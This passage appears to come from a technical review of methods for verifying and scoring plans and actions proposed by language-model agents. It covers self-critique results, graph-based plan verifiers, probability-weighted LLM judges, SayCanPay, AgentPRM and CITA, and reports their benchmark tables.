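Self-checking helped only in ordinary block-stacking. In a separate test of 500 plans from that domain, GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the invalid plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. Invalid plans outnumbered valid ones, so about a third of the plans it accepted were invalid.

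In the mystery version, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Its verdicts were still correct 79.6% of the time because most of the plans were invalid. Rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. A judge can therefore have high accuracy and still be nearly useless for search.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that criticism adds little, and that most of the gain comes from making enough attempts and having a reliable checker pick the right one. Their results support this for three of the tasks, but in ordinary block-stacking, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% for fresh attempts. So an exact validator's explanation can be useful, at least when the generator is good enough at the task to act on it.

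### Scoring the links between steps

Some faults are hard to see in any single step. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that produces two images, a poster and a chart, and then passes each to the tool meant for the other. Every step reads well and both tools accept images, but the steps are connected incorrectly.

Their verifier works on plans for software tools and treats a plan as a graph, in which each step is a node and each dependency is a link. The input includes the user's request, the description of each tool, and the types of data it takes and produces. For each link, the verifier also gets three measurements:

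- how far the output types of one tool match the input types of the next
- how often the two tools follow each other directly in the training plans
- how often the training plans put other tools between them

A small neural network then passes information along the links, so that the risk it assigns to a step can depend on the steps around it. It returns a risk for each step (a high risk means the tool is probably wrong), a risk for each link (a high risk means something is probably missing between the two steps) and a score for the whole plan.

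Hao and colleagues trained the verifier on damaged plans, as PlaSma did, but they controlled the damage more tightly. They replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted a run of steps, or merged several steps into one. The data types still had to fit afterwards, so the verifier couldn't rely on obvious mismatches. More heavily damaged plans got lower target scores instead of a single "invalid" label.

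If the plan's score is too low, a language model may change up to three of the riskiest places, choosing from at most three suggested tools for each. The system keeps the new plan only if its score is higher. The table shows how many of 500 plans per dataset matched the reference exactly when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go. In the "types checked" column, a program checked the links against a list of compatible tools, and GPT-4o then corrected the invalid links.

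| Dataset | No check | GPT-4o revises its own plan | Types checked, then revised | GNNVerifier, then revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

Self-revision made all four results worse, as it did in most of the tests by Stechly and colleagues. Exact type checking helped little on three datasets, probably because the types already matched in most faulty plans. On UltraTool, GNNVerifier beat it by only two plans out of 500. All these figures may be too low, since a valid plan that differed from the reference counted as a failure.

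Hao and colleagues also removed the part of the network that passes information between steps. With a stronger planner, the remaining scorer gave lower accuracy than using no verifier, reducing it from 41.2% to 33.0% on the AI-model tasks and from 57.0% to 50.0% on the multimedia tasks. This suggests that context matters a great deal, but PlaSma's verifier has more context than that scorer because it reads the plan so far. Hao and colleagues made no comparison with a trained verifier of PlaSma's kind.

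The clearest advantage of a whole-plan check is that it doesn't have to predict later steps. For example, it could detect that cornstarch is missing from the finished cake-flour plan.

GNNVerifier may still fail to detect a missing last step. Its training examples include plans with steps deleted from the beginning or middle, where the gap leaves a suspicious link, but they don't appear to include plans with steps cut off the end. A plan that stops too early has no link at that point to score. The verifier could still give the whole plan a lower score, but it would have had little training to do so.

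### General models as judges of finished attempts

Newer work has made general language models more useful as verifiers by reading their scores differently. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a model asked to score solutions often gives two of them the same score. This happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

Their remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 15, and gives another a 90% chance of a 14 and a 10% chance of a 13. An ordinary judge would report 14 for both. The weighted averages are 14.4 and 13.9, so the first attempt ranks higher.

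Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt at a task higher than a failed one. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring scale to 77.5% with 20 score levels. Averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria raised it to 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any one of them. None of these methods required training. The gains were modest, and the model still got more than one in five comparisons wrong.

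They can add up when there are many attempts to choose from. The system solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks with its ranking method. A perfect judge choosing from every attempt on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%, so better verification could still raise scores a lot.

One of their examples shows why it helps to see a whole attempt. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result, and both wrote a faster one. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The other built a new database for its tests and never confirmed that the two queries agreed on the real one, though each of its steps might have looked reasonable by itself.

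The judge also gives higher scores to later points in an attempt, and Kwok and colleagues suggest using it to monitor progress. That works only if the score stops rising when the agent gets stuck. Higher scores at later points don't show this, because a score that rose with every step, useful or not, would produce the same pattern.

### Feasibility and payoff

Choosing among finished attempts is safe in a test environment, where failed attempts can be discarded, but an agent in real use changes things as it goes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that can't be undone. If a verifier wrongly accepts such an action before the agent takes it, a later check can't reverse it.

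Even without such actions, feedback often comes too late. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of agents that use software tools. Going back one step left 95% of the runs unrecoverable, and going back four steps left 76% unrecoverable.

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2024), in *SayCanPay*, separate two questions about a possible action: can the agent do it now, and will it help to reach the goal soon? The language model proposes actions ("Say"), a second model estimates feasibility ("Can"), and a third estimates the payoff ("Pay"). The score for choosing the next action is

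log(p_say × p_can × p_pay)

The robot planner SayCan already used the first two parts. In one example, an agent must fetch a box from a locked room. There is a key, but a ball blocks the door, and the agent can evidently carry only one thing at a time. It can pick up either the key or the ball first, so Can gives both actions equal scores, but Pay gives picking up the ball a higher score. Without Pay, the agent takes the key, puts it down to move the ball, and then picks up the key again, so its plan has nine steps instead of seven.

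Both scoring models learn from expert plans. The Can model is trained to pick the expert's next action over an action from another point in the same plan and one from a different plan. Its training therefore includes off-topic actions, which PlaSma's main recipe lacks. But some of the actions it is trained to reject are possible. For example, the expert picks up the key later in the plan but could do so at the start.

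For Pay, the target is 1 for the last action of an expert plan and is multiplied by a fixed factor for each step back from there. With a factor of 0.6, the action three steps before the last one has a target of 0.6³, or about 0.22. Actions from other plans have a target of 0.

Hazra and colleagues tested the scores in a search that kept three plans. The table gives results per 100 problems for one of their two language models. "Short plans" reached the goal in as few steps as the expert's.

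| Task | Goal reached: Say | Say and Can | All three | Short plans: Say | Say and Can | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 54 | 68 | 70 | 20 | 47 | 52 |
| Blocks in bowls | 52 | 52 | 56 | 38 | 42 | 56 |
| Fetching objects | 72 | 94 | 94 | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| VirtualHome | 48 | 52 | 53 | 20 | 26 | 30 |

Feasibility scores contributed most to plans reaching the goal, and payoff scores mainly made the plans shorter. Each task had 100 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, although adding Pay never lowered a result in this table.

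Pay also gives the action "done task" a high score, because every expert plan ends with it. Can gives it a low score until the goal has been reached, which is the action's precondition.

Planning took about 35 seconds with this search and 9 seconds when the model simply wrote the most likely words. Nearly all the extra time went to generating more text. Can and Pay, which produce the extra scores, are small models and added almost no time.

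The scorers were much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. On harder versions of the bowl task, with new colours and more blocks, the other language model reached the goal in 96 of 100 problems without either score. It reached the goal in only 22 with the Can score and 24 with both scores. The scorers, trained on about 800 plans, overrode the generator's correct choices. An exact validator with the right rules would still have worked with new colours.

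### Promise and progress

SayCanPay learns from successful expert plans. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) also use the agent's own failures. They argue that correctness is a poor standard for an agent's actions, because an agent that clicks the wrong link on a website may only need to click the back button. They want their verifier's scores to capture both promise, the chance of success after an action, and progress, the change in that chance.

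The verifier gives each action a single score, and progress is used only in training. The loss adds the error in promise to the error in the difference between neighbouring scores. Suppose the true promise of two consecutive actions is 0.5 and 0.7. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.9 are both too high by 0.2, but their difference is right, so the progress part of the loss is zero. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.5 are also each off by 0.2, but they show a decrease instead of an increase, so the progress part is (−0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Perfect promise scores would make both parts zero. The progress term therefore affects which errors the verifier learns to avoid without adding a new goal.

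Xi and colleagues explain progress with the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Leaving the page moves the agent away from its target, but the step is necessary. An accurate promise score should already credit this step, because the agent can't succeed without logging in. The progress term probably helps because the promise scores aren't accurate.

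AgentPRM labels actions from complete runs by combining each run's final result with the verifier's current predictions for the actions in between. Math-Shepherd's method needs many extra runs from every action. It used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms. It also led to slightly worse searches.

The next table shows the success rate in WebShop with a generator of 3 billion parameters. A search of size 4 keeps four runs and tries four actions for each.

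| Scorer | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Promise only | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

AgentPRM kept improving as the search grew, while the other scorers got slightly worse at the largest size. These small declines may be chance, since there were only 100 shopping tasks, but AgentPRM's lead of about 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead was smaller elsewhere. In BabyAI, at search size 8, AgentPRM scored 89.8 and the promise-only verifier scored 89.1.

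A search like this needs a separate copy of the environment for each surviving run, because each run changes the environment differently. Simulated shops are easy to copy. An agent working in someone's real email account has only one copy, so it can score several actions but has to commit to one.

Training has the same problem, since repeated runs are unsafe or impossible where actions have lasting effects. Oh and colleagues avoid training a verifier at all. They compare two versions of the agent's own language model, from before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward), and score an action by

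β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant. If training raised the probability of "check the address" from 0.2 to 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69. If it lowered the probability of "send now" from 0.3 to 0.1, the logarithm is −1.10. They prove that this equals the action's advantage over the average action if the trained model is optimal for its training objective, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the old model.

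Real models are not optimal, and if training made a bad action more likely, that action's score goes up. The method also requires probabilities from both versions of the model, which many developers don't release. In tests reported by Oh and colleagues, it beat specially trained reward models at choosing among eight runs. The tests used the scores to choose or diagnose recorded runs, not to stop an action before it happened.

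### Comparing possible actions with one another

An agent's preferences are a weak guide to the next action. Li and colleagues looked at points where recorded runs had continued with different tools. At 49% of these points, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative.

CITA trains a verifier on pairs of possible actions in the same situation. The training penalises the error in each score and also the error in the gap between the two scores. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.6 and 0.4. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are far off but rank the better action first, while scores of 0.55 and 0.58 are closer to the true values but rank the worse action first. Penalising only the error in each score favours the second pair, while the gap penalty favours the first. AgentPRM's progress term compares an action with the one before it, but an agent choosing what to do next needs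 to compare the alternatives.

A recorded run shows only what happened after the action the agent took, so Li and colleagues get their pairs from three sources. Some come from different runs that passed through similar situations. For others, a language model predicts how the task would continue after each action. The rest come from a simulator built on a map of which tools have followed which, so no real tool has to run.

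At each step the agent proposes several tool calls, and CITA runs the one with the highest product of estimated success and confidence. Li and colleagues also use the scores to train the agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed with a 7-billion-parameter generator. GPT-4o judged completion from the record of each run.

| Benchmark | Average tool calls | ReAct (prompting only) | AgentPRM | Best earlier method | CITA |
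|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 13.5 | 22.7% | 24.7% | 32.7% | 47.8% |
| TOUCAN | 3.2 | 32.7% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 54.2% |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 6.4 | 31.0% | 27.8% | 43.2% | 48.3% |

Across these benchmarks and two generators, CITA beat the best earlier method by 9.9 points on average. AgentPRM did worse than simple prompting on two of the three benchmarks, so its success in WebShop didn't carry over, at least in the version Li and colleagues ran.

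CITA's gain comes partly from comparing actions and partly from the agent having learned from the scores. Leaving out the gap penalty lowered the average success rate from 49.7% to 41.9%, which suggests that comparison matters. Leaving out the simulated pairs lowered it further, to 38.6%. This is surprising, because the simulator draws every tool's success rate from around the same overall average and treats common transitions as reliable, so the pairs contain very little information about which sequences work. Perhaps the verifier learns how to compare actions from the large number of simulated examples, and learns which actions to prefer from the other two sources.

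On new pairs from TOUCAN, the predicted gap was off by 0.21 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a promising action from a hopeless one, but not to choose reliably between actions with a 60% and a 50% chance of success.

Like PlaSma's search, CITA always accepts at least one option, however low the scores. In a benchmark, the worst result is a failed task, but before an agent deletes a file, it would be safer to require a minimum score and ask the user if no action reaches it. However, training on gaps mainly improves the order of the scores, which isn't enough for a threshold.
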